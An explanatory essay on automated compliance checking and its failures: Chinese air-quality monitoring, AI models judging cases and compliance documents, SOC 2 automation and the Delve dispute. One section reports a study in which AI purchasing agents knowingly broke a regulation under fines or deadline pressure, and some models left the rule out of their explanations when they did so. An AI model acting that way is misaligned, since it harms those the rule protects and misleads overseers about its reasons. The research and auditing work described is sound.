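Between 2012 and 2014, China's government automated the reporting of air quality readings. City environmental bureaus had previously collected the readings and passed them to the central government, which didn't validate them. City leaders' careers depended partly on the numbers, and a bureau could drop the readings from bad hours or write down a lower figure. Monitoring stations now send their readings directly to the central authorities in real time through a national network. Software compares neighboring stations and raises an alert when their readings are inconsistent.

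*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 air-quality stations in 123 Chinese cities. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, equal to 35% of the average level afterward, and the increase lasted. The stations used the same instruments for coarse particles before and after the switch. Satellite estimates and readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities didn't change when the stations switched, so the increase came from more accurate reporting rather than dirtier air.

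Data on two other pollutants strengthen this interpretation. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulfur dioxide showed no clear change. Officials had little to gain by falsifying either, because coarse particles determined a city's pollution score more than 90% of the time. A purely technical improvement in reporting would probably have affected the reported levels of all three pollutants.

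Not every city had been cheating on a large scale. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the jump separately for 74 cities and found it statistically significant in 33, as the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) also reports. In 12 cities it exceeded 75 micrograms. Underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. The quality of human reporting therefore varied widely, and cities that had reported honestly gained little accuracy from automation.

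The residents had been making decisions based on the false figures. After the switch, online searches for face masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by nearly a fifth. The new system came with a lot of publicity about air pollution, so the more accurate figures don't explain the whole increase.

### Clean air within three kilometers

After automated monitoring stopped cities from altering their pollution data, some cleaned the air around the monitors instead. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite estimates of fine particles to compare areas near monitors with areas that had none. After automation, the air within three kilometers of a monitor became 3.2% cleaner relative to unmonitored areas, but the improvement for whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between monitored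 and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had previously manipulated their data.

Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents, from 72 cities, that mention measures near air-quality monitors, such as suppressing dust or restricting traffic. In a cruder case, Caixin Global (2018) reported that the city of Shaoyang sent two trucks to spray water vapor near two monitoring stations during a bout of smog.

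Restricting traffic around a monitor is substitution in the strict sense, since every reading is true but the readings no longer represent the city. However, people who live near a monitor do breathe cleaner air, and 3.2% looks small next to the old misreporting. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers fine particles measured by satellite and the second covers coarse particles in official reports. It still suggests that China replaced a large distortion with a smaller one.

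Cities still maintained the automated stations, which gave them chances to tamper. In Xi'an, for example, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. To prevent this, the central government chose six private firms by tender in 2016 to take over the maintenance, and paid them directly. It also spread each firm's work across several provinces so that none would get too close to local officials. As in Gujarat, the monitored party could no longer choose or pay the monitor.

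Cities could still offer these firms other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, examined contracts that local environmental bureaus awarded to the six firms, generally for extra monitoring stations outside the urban core. After the reform, a city was 16.6 percentage points more likely to have given a contract to the firm running its official stations, from a base of 12.5%. Once such a contract was signed, reported pollution fell, but satellite estimates of it didn't. Authorities also took fewer actions against polluters near the stations.

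Nobody has documents that show a deal, and satellite estimates are imprecise. But Fisman and colleagues found that the reform led to extra contracts only where the city's leader would be under 58 at the next round of promotions, and so still young enough to be promoted. A firm that already has technicians in a city might also win more work there for ordinary reasons, but that wouldn't explain why the effect depended on the leader's age.

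### Promises to self-police

In Gujarat and China, the government decided how the checking would work. Companies that use compliance software mostly check themselves, so American evidence on self-regulation is relevant. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, looking for the conditions under which facilities that had promised to police their own compliance kept that promise.

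Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record. Those that had committed without an explicit threat of penalties were also more likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a firm's own sense of obligation but can't replace enforcement.

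The study was observational. Regulators choose whom to inspect and firms choose whether to make a promise, so closely watched facilities may have differed in other ways. The finding still raises a problem for O'Keefe and Frazier's suggestion of fewer inspections for firms that use an approved AI compliance tool. If surveillance helps make firms keep such commitments, fewer inspections would remove a reason to use the tool properly. A safer version would reduce routine paperwork for these firms but keep surprise inspections. The result on poor compliers also suggests that a firm's record should affect whether it gets the reward.

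### If the firm hires the AI

The reforms that worked best used an independent checker, re-checks that nobody could predict or avoid, and a measurement close to the harm. The lender's compliance software uses none of these by default.

| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who re-checks the results | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Almost nobody | Pollution, often with invented readings |
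| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, from a central fund | Engineers, at random and unannounced | Pollution at the plant |
| China, after automation | The central government sets up the network | Software that compares nearby stations | Air at the station |
| Lender's software | The lender | Nobody, unless a regulator does | Dates on review records |

Replacing the dated-record query with an AI agent would improve the last column, but it wouldn't change who chooses the checker. The agent's vendor needs the lender's fee, and it sets the agent's instructions and passing score. A vendor that lowered ComplianceAgent's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70, for instance, would have more satisfied customers, few of whom would question the change.

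Shopping for a lenient checker would also become easier. A plant in Gujarat had to rely on an auditor's reputation, but a lender could run five products on its own files in an afternoon and buy the one that reports the fewest problems. Some buyers will want a strict tool because they fear a data leak. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But that premium didn't stop most of the false reporting, and lenders would be less willing to pay it the more they had to hide.

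A regulator could assign the AI checker and pay for it from a fee on all lenders. China's experience suggests that this wouldn't be enough if the vendor also hopes to sell the lender consulting or other software. The regulator would have to restrict those sales too, or at least require the vendor to disclose them. But restrictions might deter good vendors, which Fisman and colleagues suspect is why China's government let the six firms keep bidding for city contracts.

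Random re-checks would be cheap for a check like the lender's. Suppose 12% of its 2,000 accounts have needless access, but the dashboard shows almost none. If an examiner picks 40 accounts at random and investigates them by hand, the chance that she finds no problem is

0.88⁴⁰ ≈ 0.006

or less than 1%. A sample of 40 is much worse at finding rare failures. If only 1% of accounts had needless access, she would miss all of them about two times in three.

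A re-check has to use new evidence. The engineers in Gujarat took their own samples instead of rereading the auditors' reports. If the regulator runs a second AI agent on the records the lender supplied, that agent may catch the first agent's mistakes in reasoning, but not false or missing records. To find those, the examiner would need to get access logs directly from the lender's systems or ask employees what they use the data for.

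The examiner could also plant a test case. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Changing a factory's pollution would be difficult, but the examiner could have the lender's systems administrator create an account for a fictional employee who moved to marketing in March and still opens loan files. If the AI checker passes that account, she will know it can miss access that should have been removed, which 2,000 valid review records couldn't show.

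Measuring the outcome is the hardest feature to copy. Engineers can measure the waste in a liter of water, but no instrument measures whether access is appropriate, so the AI's results have to be compared with the judgment of people who understand the business. Those people will sometimes disagree, so a vendor paid for accuracy, as the Gujarat auditors were in the second year, would have a reason to learn the examiners' habits as well as the law.

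## Experiments on how people and AI systems interpret rules

Examiners can disagree about whether an employee's access is appropriate because "appropriate" is a vague word. But 52 programmers also produced very different results when they turned a speed limit into code, even though a speed limit is about as precise as law gets. They all had the same rule and the same facts, so the experiment tested how they translated the rule. Later experiments had AI models interpret rules instead. Some models applied the law more strictly than people did, while others approved documents that lawyers had doubts about.

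### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented the experiment in 2013. One file held the speeds that a Toyota Prius's onboard computer had recorded over an hour-long commute, and a second held the speed limits for the route. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had no legal training. Each had two weeks to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets.

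One group had to implement "the letter of the law", and another its intent. A third group received a detailed specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The University of Oxford's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

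The range is so wide because the law doesn't define what counts as one speeding offense when a machine measures speed continuously. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and a driver spends five minutes at 58 mph in a 55 mph zone. A program that counts each reading issues 300 tickets. A program that counts the whole stretch as one offense issues a single ticket, and one with a 5 mph tolerance issues none. Police officers with speed guns never had to make this choice. Hills also pushed the car over the limit even when the cruise control was set exactly at it.

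All the programmers knew the limit, so they differed only over the unwritten practice around it. The experiment therefore suggests that rules, as well as standards, leave room for interpretation. Even if the lender's regulation said "reviewed by a manager every 90 days", a vendor would still have to decide whether a review that is 30 days late counts as one violation or thirty.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself. Harry Surden, who moderated the session, pointed out that tax software such as TurboTax contains many similar decisions, which the Internal Revenue Service accepts more or less without question.

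Real programs should diverge less than the students' did, because the students were writing code for an exercise and a police department would presumably notice 300 tickets for one drive before mailing them. But testing catches absurd results more easily than plausible ones, and a dashboard that passes 2,000 accounts doesn't look absurd. Shay and colleagues wanted someone with rule-making authority to settle such details in a specification, followed by rigorous testing.

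*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, a later article by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), argues that code forces its designers to make every decision about context in advance. Designers can do this for some kinds of leniency, such as the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow. For leniency that nobody can reduce to a number, the article suggests keeping people in one part of the process whenever another part becomes automatic. The problem is smaller with language models, which can consider context when a case arises.

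### Why fact-trained models judged more harshly

Instead of writing out a rule in code, a company can train a model on examples that people have labeled. It then has to decide whether to ask those people, for example, if a dog in a photo is large or if the dog breaks a building's rule against large dogs. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the answers to these two kinds of question differ, though they ought to match.

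The researchers invented four codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they used 2,000 images or comments. One group of online workers never saw the code and only recorded which features were present in each item. If a worker found any of the three, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another group read the code and judged whether the item broke it. Twenty people from each group assessed each item.

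People found fewer violations when they were judging whether something broke the rule. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments but 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs, or three to four people out of twenty. A gap that large can reverse a majority. If 11 of 20 people call a dog large but only 7 of another 20 say it breaks the rule, a model trained on the first group's answers will prohibit a dog that most of the second group would have allowed.

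Missing context doesn't explain the difference, because people who were recording features hardly changed their answers when the researchers told them that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could hurt somebody. If someone wrongly reports a violation, the dog's owner might lose their home, whereas calling a medium-sized dog large is only a factual mistake. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but the direction of the difference is consistent with it.

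Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's judgments about the rule. Models trained on the factual labels reported more violations where people saw none, because the people who supplied those labels didn't know they were accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy as much as discarding at least half of the training data.

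The harsher models may have been right, since the codes did prohibit the listed features and a strict reader could say that people in the second group had failed to apply them. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct. For a compliance check, the answer depends on who has authority over the rule. If regulators and courts judge as the second group did, a model trained on facts will misstate the law as they apply it. But the workers weren't lawyers and knew that their answers wouldn't harm any dog owner, so regulators and courts may judge differently.

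The models were small image and text classifiers, far simpler than current language models. A modern agent can read a rule without this training, so we can learn little about such agents from the size of the effect on accuracy. The finding about people is more durable, because a vendor can give even the newest agent an old-fashioned checklist. Suppose the lender's agent has to flag anyone who has changed departments and still opens loan files. It will flag an employee who is finishing her last two cases at her old manager's request, though a privacy officer would probably say yes if asked whether her access was appropriate.

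### Language models as strict judges

An agent without a checklist might give that employee the benefit of the doubt, or it might apply only the words of the policy. Experiments with simulated court cases suggest the second. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

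Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the original experiment had behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. They describe it as a formalist, a judge who applies legal rules without regard to the wider merits of the case.

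Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, against 61 federal judges. In the case, which Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, summarizes, a passenger is hurt in a traffic accident while a friend is driving. The court has to decide which state's law applies. Some American courts use a fixed rule for this and choose the state where the accident happened. Others use a standard and look for the state with the closest connection to the dispute. The experiment varied the legal test, the location of the accident and how sympathetic the parties were. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, as Posner said in an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

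GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can apply a standard reliably in a fairly clear case, which seems promising for agents that have to apply standards. But researchers can mark an answer correct only if the case has a correct answer, and standards matter most in cases that don't have one. A judge who reaches an unexpected result under a standard may have made a mistake or may have used the discretion that the standard grants. The score is therefore little evidence of how GPT-5 would handle the case of the employee with two unfinished loans.

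Ignoring sympathy also does not necessarily narrow the law. A war criminal's pleasant character has no obvious bearing on what a precedent means, so GPT-4o may have read the law more faithfully than the judges did. The same strictness would be harder to defend in the case of the manager whose hospital stay delayed her review by a day.

In the lecture, Posner explained this by saying that models learn from the formal reasons judges publish, which may leave out what actually moved them. If he is right, training on more opinions won't supply the missing part. It could also teach models the judges' habits. In many American employment cases, for example, the judge accepted a grievance procedure without examining it. No experiment here tests whether models trained on such cases copy that deference, but a vendor could find out by giving a model the facts of *Leopold*.

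Other research compares models with judges on sentencing, where no single answer is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, but it is better evidence of consistency than of good judgment, because a model can score well by avoiding extreme sentences. If three judges sentence the same offender to two, four and nine years, their average is five years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.7 years on average. A model that gives six years is off by only one, even if it overlooked the reason the first judge was lenient.

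### How models scored compliance documents

Compliance staff spend more time reading company documents than deciding appeals. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on reading such documents, using the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how they built and tested high-risk systems. Hardly any of this documentation is public, so the researchers generated 120 excerpts with a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

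The model first generated descriptions of fictional AI systems for eight uses, such as credit scoring and supervising exams. It was then given one of five articles of the act and generated a plan for whether and how a system would violate it. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of technical documentation to match the plan. The researchers intended a third of the excerpts to comply and the rest to contain some violation.

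Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, labeled the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt on how likely the system was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. More than half of the compliance scores were 2, 3 or 4, so the test contains many doubtful cases, which ComplianceAgent's fifteen blunt texts lacked.

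The experts agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one unusually strict and the other unusually lenient, and without them alpha rises to 0.786. For one credit-scoring system, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5.

Marino and colleagues gave ten language models the same excerpts and compared their scores with the experts' median. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that squares the distance between two scores, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.863, and was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini agreed least, with a kappa of 0.624.

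The best model did not necessarily outperform the experts, because alpha and kappa are different statistics and taking the median of three expert ratings hides disagreement. For example, a model that gives the disputed credit-scoring system a 5 matches the median exactly, although one expert thought the system very probably broke the law.

Some models were much too lenient. o3 mini gave higher scores than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and lower scores on only 2%. GPT-4o's scores were 0.46 points too high on average. Balagopalan and colleagues found the opposite. Leniency is more dangerous for compliance than harshness, because an employee will complain if an agent wrongly flags her, but few people investigate a pass. Prompting GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced the leniency but made its scores worse in other ways.

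GPT-5 showed almost no leniency, with scores averaging 0.07 points below the experts'. GPT-4o scored too leniently, but it ranked the excerpts from least to most compliant just as well as GPT-5 did (a rank correlation of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for GPT-5). A company could correct some of GPT-4o's leniency by comparing a sample of its scores with experts' and raising the passing score.

The high agreement is encouraging for translation, because the models were reading legal duties that leave plenty to judgment. But the test may be easier than real work, because GPT-4.1 mini planned each violation before writing it into the text, while a real company may leave out embarrassing details. The systems in the documents also don't exist, so neither experts nor models could check whether the documents were true. If a bank writes that a person reviews every refused loan, a model can judge whether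 such a review would satisfy the act, but it can't tell from the document whether the review happens.

### When a fine becomes a price

Lawyers have long argued over whether a contract is a promise that a party must keep or a choice between performing it and paying damages. Rizner, who works for the legal technology company Filevine, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that this dispute makes choosing a language model a legal judgment. The same question applies to regulation, where an agent might fully understand a legal duty and still treat the fine as the price of ignoring it.

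Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this with twelve models. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant, was told to watch costs and delivery times, and had to recommend a vendor for toner cartridges. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000, and the certified vendors were slower and more expensive. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

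The researchers varied how the instructions described the regulation and what they said about enforcement. They ran each combination 25 times. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified vendor.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Said to be optional, large fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
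| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Flash always followed the rule when it was a plain command. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only about a third of the time. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance, the expected fine is $240, and choosing the cheapest vendor saves $2,400, so breaking the rule saves more than it costs on average. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini always complied.

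Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. The explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a service parents could buy. Something similar may have happened here, but the instructions both named a fine and revealed that enforcement was weak. An agent that had assumed strict enforcement would then have a reason to comply less, even if it had been weighing the consequences all along. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to mention the fine without giving the odds of an audit.

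Five of the twelve models did not show the effect and still complied every time when a small fine accompanied a command. With only 25 attempts per combination, chance could explain small differences, but not a fall from 100% to 34%.

In the condition shown in the last column, the instructions said outright that certification wasn't mandatory, so an agent that picked the cheap vendor arguably understood them correctly. Okamoto and colleagues count this choice as noncompliance and include it in their headline range of 43.5% to 89.5% compliance across models, so the range reflects how cautious the models were as well as how well they followed instructions.

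Pressure from colleagues reduced compliance more than fines did. When the instructions used neutral wording and mentioned a small fine, an employee's plea that a deadline was close reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model. The researchers then added an order to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user requested. Compliance fully recovered in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, and rose to only 45% in GPT-OSS-120B.

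In most of these failures, the agent understood the rule. In 96% of 6,743 violations, it mentioned the regulation in its stated reasons and then recommended an uncertified vendor anyway. A model could therefore do well on AIReg-Bench and still recommend breaking the law when someone is in a hurry. At the lender, an agent might know that an employee no longer needs loan files and still approve her access because her manager writes that a customer is waiting. On the dashboard, that approval would look the same as one caused by misreading "appropriate".

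Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving penalty figures out of the instructions for models that treat them as prices. That might work for a purchasing assistant, but an agent that reads regulations and enforcement news will find the figures itself. Asking the agent to double-check its answer is another safeguard, and it takes almost no effort. When a user did this, most models kept compliant recommendations 80% to 100% of the time and often corrected noncompliant ones.

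### What newer models change

Some of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers of an earlier generation, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025. Most of the purchasing agents ran on newer models, but ten of the twelve models were open ones of the kind that companies customize, and the other two were fast, cheap versions from Google and xAI. The strongest models on sale at the end of 2026 could behave differently. The speed-limit experiment and the study of labels are older still, but their main findings are about people.

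Comparisons between older and newer models give mixed results. GPT-5 was less lenient than GPT-4o with compliance documents, but just as formalist when acting as a judge. On Vals AI's *CaseLaw leaderboard*, which Vals AI has since archived, GPT-5.5 answered 66% of questions correctly, while the much older GPT-4.1 answered 70%. Grok 4.3 led with 79%. A four-point gap on one benchmark isn't much, but a company can't assume a newer model will be better at its particular legal task.

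AI progress may also favor narrow checks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. For example, checking that a manager reviewed an account within 90 days is a verifiable task, while judging whether the employee's access is appropriate is open-ended. If the chasm is real, vendors will have a stronger reason to break "appropriate" into parts that a model can verify. The resulting check would become more accurate each year but would cover only part of the rule.

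Better models seem to reduce the narrowing that comes from misreading a legal text or setting the bar too low. The narrowing that remains will probably be harder to notice, because an agent gives a fluent explanation with every pass. Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the four most compliant purchasing agents, but when they broke the rule, they were the most likely to leave it out of their explanations.

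An examiner could use the design of these experiments to test the lender's agent without relying on the explanations. She could give the agent the same fifty accounts twice, adding a note the second time that audits are rare or that the manager has a deadline. Neither fact affects whether access is appropriate, so the agent's decisions shouldn't change more than they usually do between runs. She wouldn't need experts to agree on the right answer for every account. But an agent that always accepts a signed review as proof would pass this test, so she would still have to plant an account that ought to fail.

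## Automated compliance in security audits, banks and websites

An examiner can plant a test account because she has authority over the lender, but most people who rely on automated compliance don't have that authority. A company choosing a payroll provider sees a security report, a detective sees a bank's note about a customer, and a blind shopper gets whatever website passed its owner's accessibility scan. Software does much of the checking in all three cases, and accountants, bankers and web developers have had years to find out what it misses.

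### How software prepares a SOC 2 report

Suppose the lender wants to hire a payroll provider, which will hold its employees' bank details. The lender can't inspect the provider's computers, so it asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the provider's *controls*, meaning safeguards such as access reviews, backups and encrypted laptops. The accountant examines whether the controls suit the provider's systems and, in a "Type II" report, whether they worked over a set period. The AICPA, the professional body for American certified public accountants (CPAs), introduced SOC reports in 2011.

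No law requires a SOC 2 report, but customers require one in their contracts. The chief executive of Coverbase, a software vendor, wrote in Corporate Compliance Insights that procurement teams demand the report, feel reassured once they have it and move on. In this market, it is therefore customers who might accept a pass as proof.

Accountants used to ask clients for dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets as evidence. Compliance platforms now connect to the client's systems and pull the data into a live dashboard, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026. Channel Insider's *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* describes products sold as AI agents that are supposed to gather evidence from Amazon's cloud service, the code-hosting site GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

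Automated checks improve on screenshots for simple settings such as laptop encryption. A screenshot shows that one laptop was encrypted on one afternoon, while a connected platform can check all 300 laptops every night.

Software is much worse at judging whether a company has chosen the right controls. A payroll provider and a maker of mobile games may both encrypt their laptops, but only the payroll provider has to worry about an employee redirecting somebody's salary. If the platform offers both companies the same list of controls, both can pass every test while the payroll provider has no control against that theft. A platform also can't test a system that nobody connected to it.

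### The accountants' warning

The February article quotes members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group who object to how vendors sell the software, not to the software itself. Dozens of vendors now compete, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, although SOC 2 examinations never use that word. Most vendors can't sign the reports because they aren't CPA firms, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to which they refer clients. The marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

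This gives accountants a reason to please the vendors that send them clients. Sean Linton, who chairs the working group, said vendors were trying to dictate how accountants perform examinations without understanding the standards accountants must follow. His colleague Terry O'Brien said any five reports from such an operation would be identical except for the client's logo.

Linton and O'Brien have a financial interest in this argument because their firms lose business to cheap reports. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and a startup with ten employees may indeed be unable to afford a traditional examination. But anyone can test Linton and O'Brien's warning, because if accountants are tailoring their work, the examinations of two different businesses should differ.

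The AICPA began using this test in May 2026. Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which outside accountants examine samples of their work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA issued an alert advising reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. It also advises them to ask how the firm uses platforms and whether it finishes examinations implausibly fast. Where reviewers see elevated risk, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm and look for identical risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes or testing procedures.

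One file can't reveal duplication because there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose a firm uses the same template, unaltered, for half of its engagements, and the reviewer picks five at random. The chance that she gets at least two templated files is

1 − 6/32 ≈ 81%

If the firm does this for only a fifth of its engagements, the chance falls to 26%. A review of five files is therefore enough to find a firm that relies on templates for most of its work, but it will often miss one that uses them only when it is busy.

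A reviewer who finds such engagements will probably call them "nonconforming", which means the firm didn't follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may then have to change its quality system or pay outsiders to review completed work. So the AICPA has refused to treat a completed report as proof of a proper examination.

The new comparison is also a proxy, and it will get easier to pass. A language model can turn one risk assessment into five that differ in wording, order and sample size, with almost no effort and without anyone doing more testing. Reviewers who look only for duplicates would pass all five. The questions about timing are harder to get around, because a partner who signs forty reports in a week has to explain when she read the evidence. As with India's factory auditors, the best re-check would collect fresh evidence from the client.

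Outside peer review, it isn't obvious who would notice a bad report. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver points out that the AICPA controls accreditation, state boards govern individual accountants and the Securities and Exchange Commission gets involved when public companies are affected, but he finds it less clear who checks the reports that private companies use to win contracts.

### The accusations against Delve

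Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells compliance software and promises that AI will make compliance faster. In March 2026, an anonymous author published a long attack on the company, titled *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). The author claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and to have compared notes with others.

DeepDelver alleged that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place, along with three invented security incidents and ten default risks to accept. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve drafted auditors' conclusions and that accounting firms signed them without real testing. Customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work, and DeepDelver said that more than half of the measures on their own company's page didn't exist.

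Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it doesn't conduct audits or issue reports, and that licensed auditors, whom customers can choose, test the controls independently. It said the minutes and policies were templates that customers are responsible for reviewing and changing. It also argued that overlap between reports was to be expected, because most platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on widely accepted standards.

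The numbers in the dispute come from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a text analysis found nearly identical boilerplate in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports contained the same auditor conclusion, with the same word missing from one sentence.

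These figures show copying, but they are weaker evidence of fraud than they look. Accountants write opinions in standard language so that readers can spot an unusual one. An honest firm that tested every control could still paste its conclusion from a template that contains a typo. The evidence of fraud would be much stronger if different companies had identical test results, or if auditors never found an exception.

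IANS also reports a more serious allegation by DeepDelver, that auditors' conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. A Type II conclusion covers whether controls worked throughout the period, so nobody can honestly reach it before the period ends. A draft with blanks for the results would be harmless, though, and the dispute is partly about whether these documents were drafts.

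Delve has since conceded part of the criticism. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, apologized to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halting any automation that interacted with auditors' work. He still called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, and said the evidence pointed to an attacker who had bought the product under false pretenses and stolen company data.

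Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the startup accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, had parted ways with the company, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*.

None of this establishes that anyone invented evidence. A company might halt automation because it was improper or because customers had become nervous, and an investor may leave to protect its own reputation. The theft, if it happened, wouldn't make the leaked reports false. Better evidence could come from the free repeat audits and simulated attacks that Delve offered its customers. If new auditors found the same controls working at most companies, the worst accusations would look doubtful. But the customers with the weakest security have the least reason to accept the offer, so even a good result might not be representative.

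### Fraud and drift in the same report

The AICPA's working group described how an accountant under pressure to finish in a week may perform every test the platform suggests without asking whether those tests suit the client. Every statement in the resulting report can be true. This differs from signing a conclusion without testing anything, which is fraud or gross negligence that automation only makes faster.

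A customer who accepts a template falls between these cases. DeepDelver's company adopted Delve's default policies because nobody had time to rewrite them, although its staff knew that they described safeguards the company didn't have. DeepDelver's admission of this is more believable than the claims about other people's motives because it goes against DeepDelver's own interest. People knew that the records were false, so this wasn't innocent drift. But the company had set out to buy security paperwork quickly, and the product made the false version easier to produce than the true one.

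Price adds to this pressure. DeepDelver says that Delve cut its quote from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations while adding a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, or simulated attack. If that is accurate, the whole fee would cover only the penetration test, at $30 an hour. Gujarat's factories also paid less for audits than proper testing cost. The comparison is at most suggestive, because startups with investors' money often sell below cost to win customers.

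Scape, one of Delve's customers, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve, and it treated the question of who had verified them as separate. Buyers often miss this distinction. A company with a worthless report may have excellent security, but its customers can't tell it apart from a company with a worthless report and poor security.

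### Why banks send so many reports

SOC 2 audits may pass companies too easily, while banks' anti-money-laundering software flags far too much.

American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime, usually within 30 days of detecting them. Software compares customers' transactions with patterns called scenarios. One scenario might be three cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 within two weeks, because banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 and criminals try to stay below that limit. A match produces an alert, which an analyst either closes or investigates further. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, whose database police and prosecutors can search.

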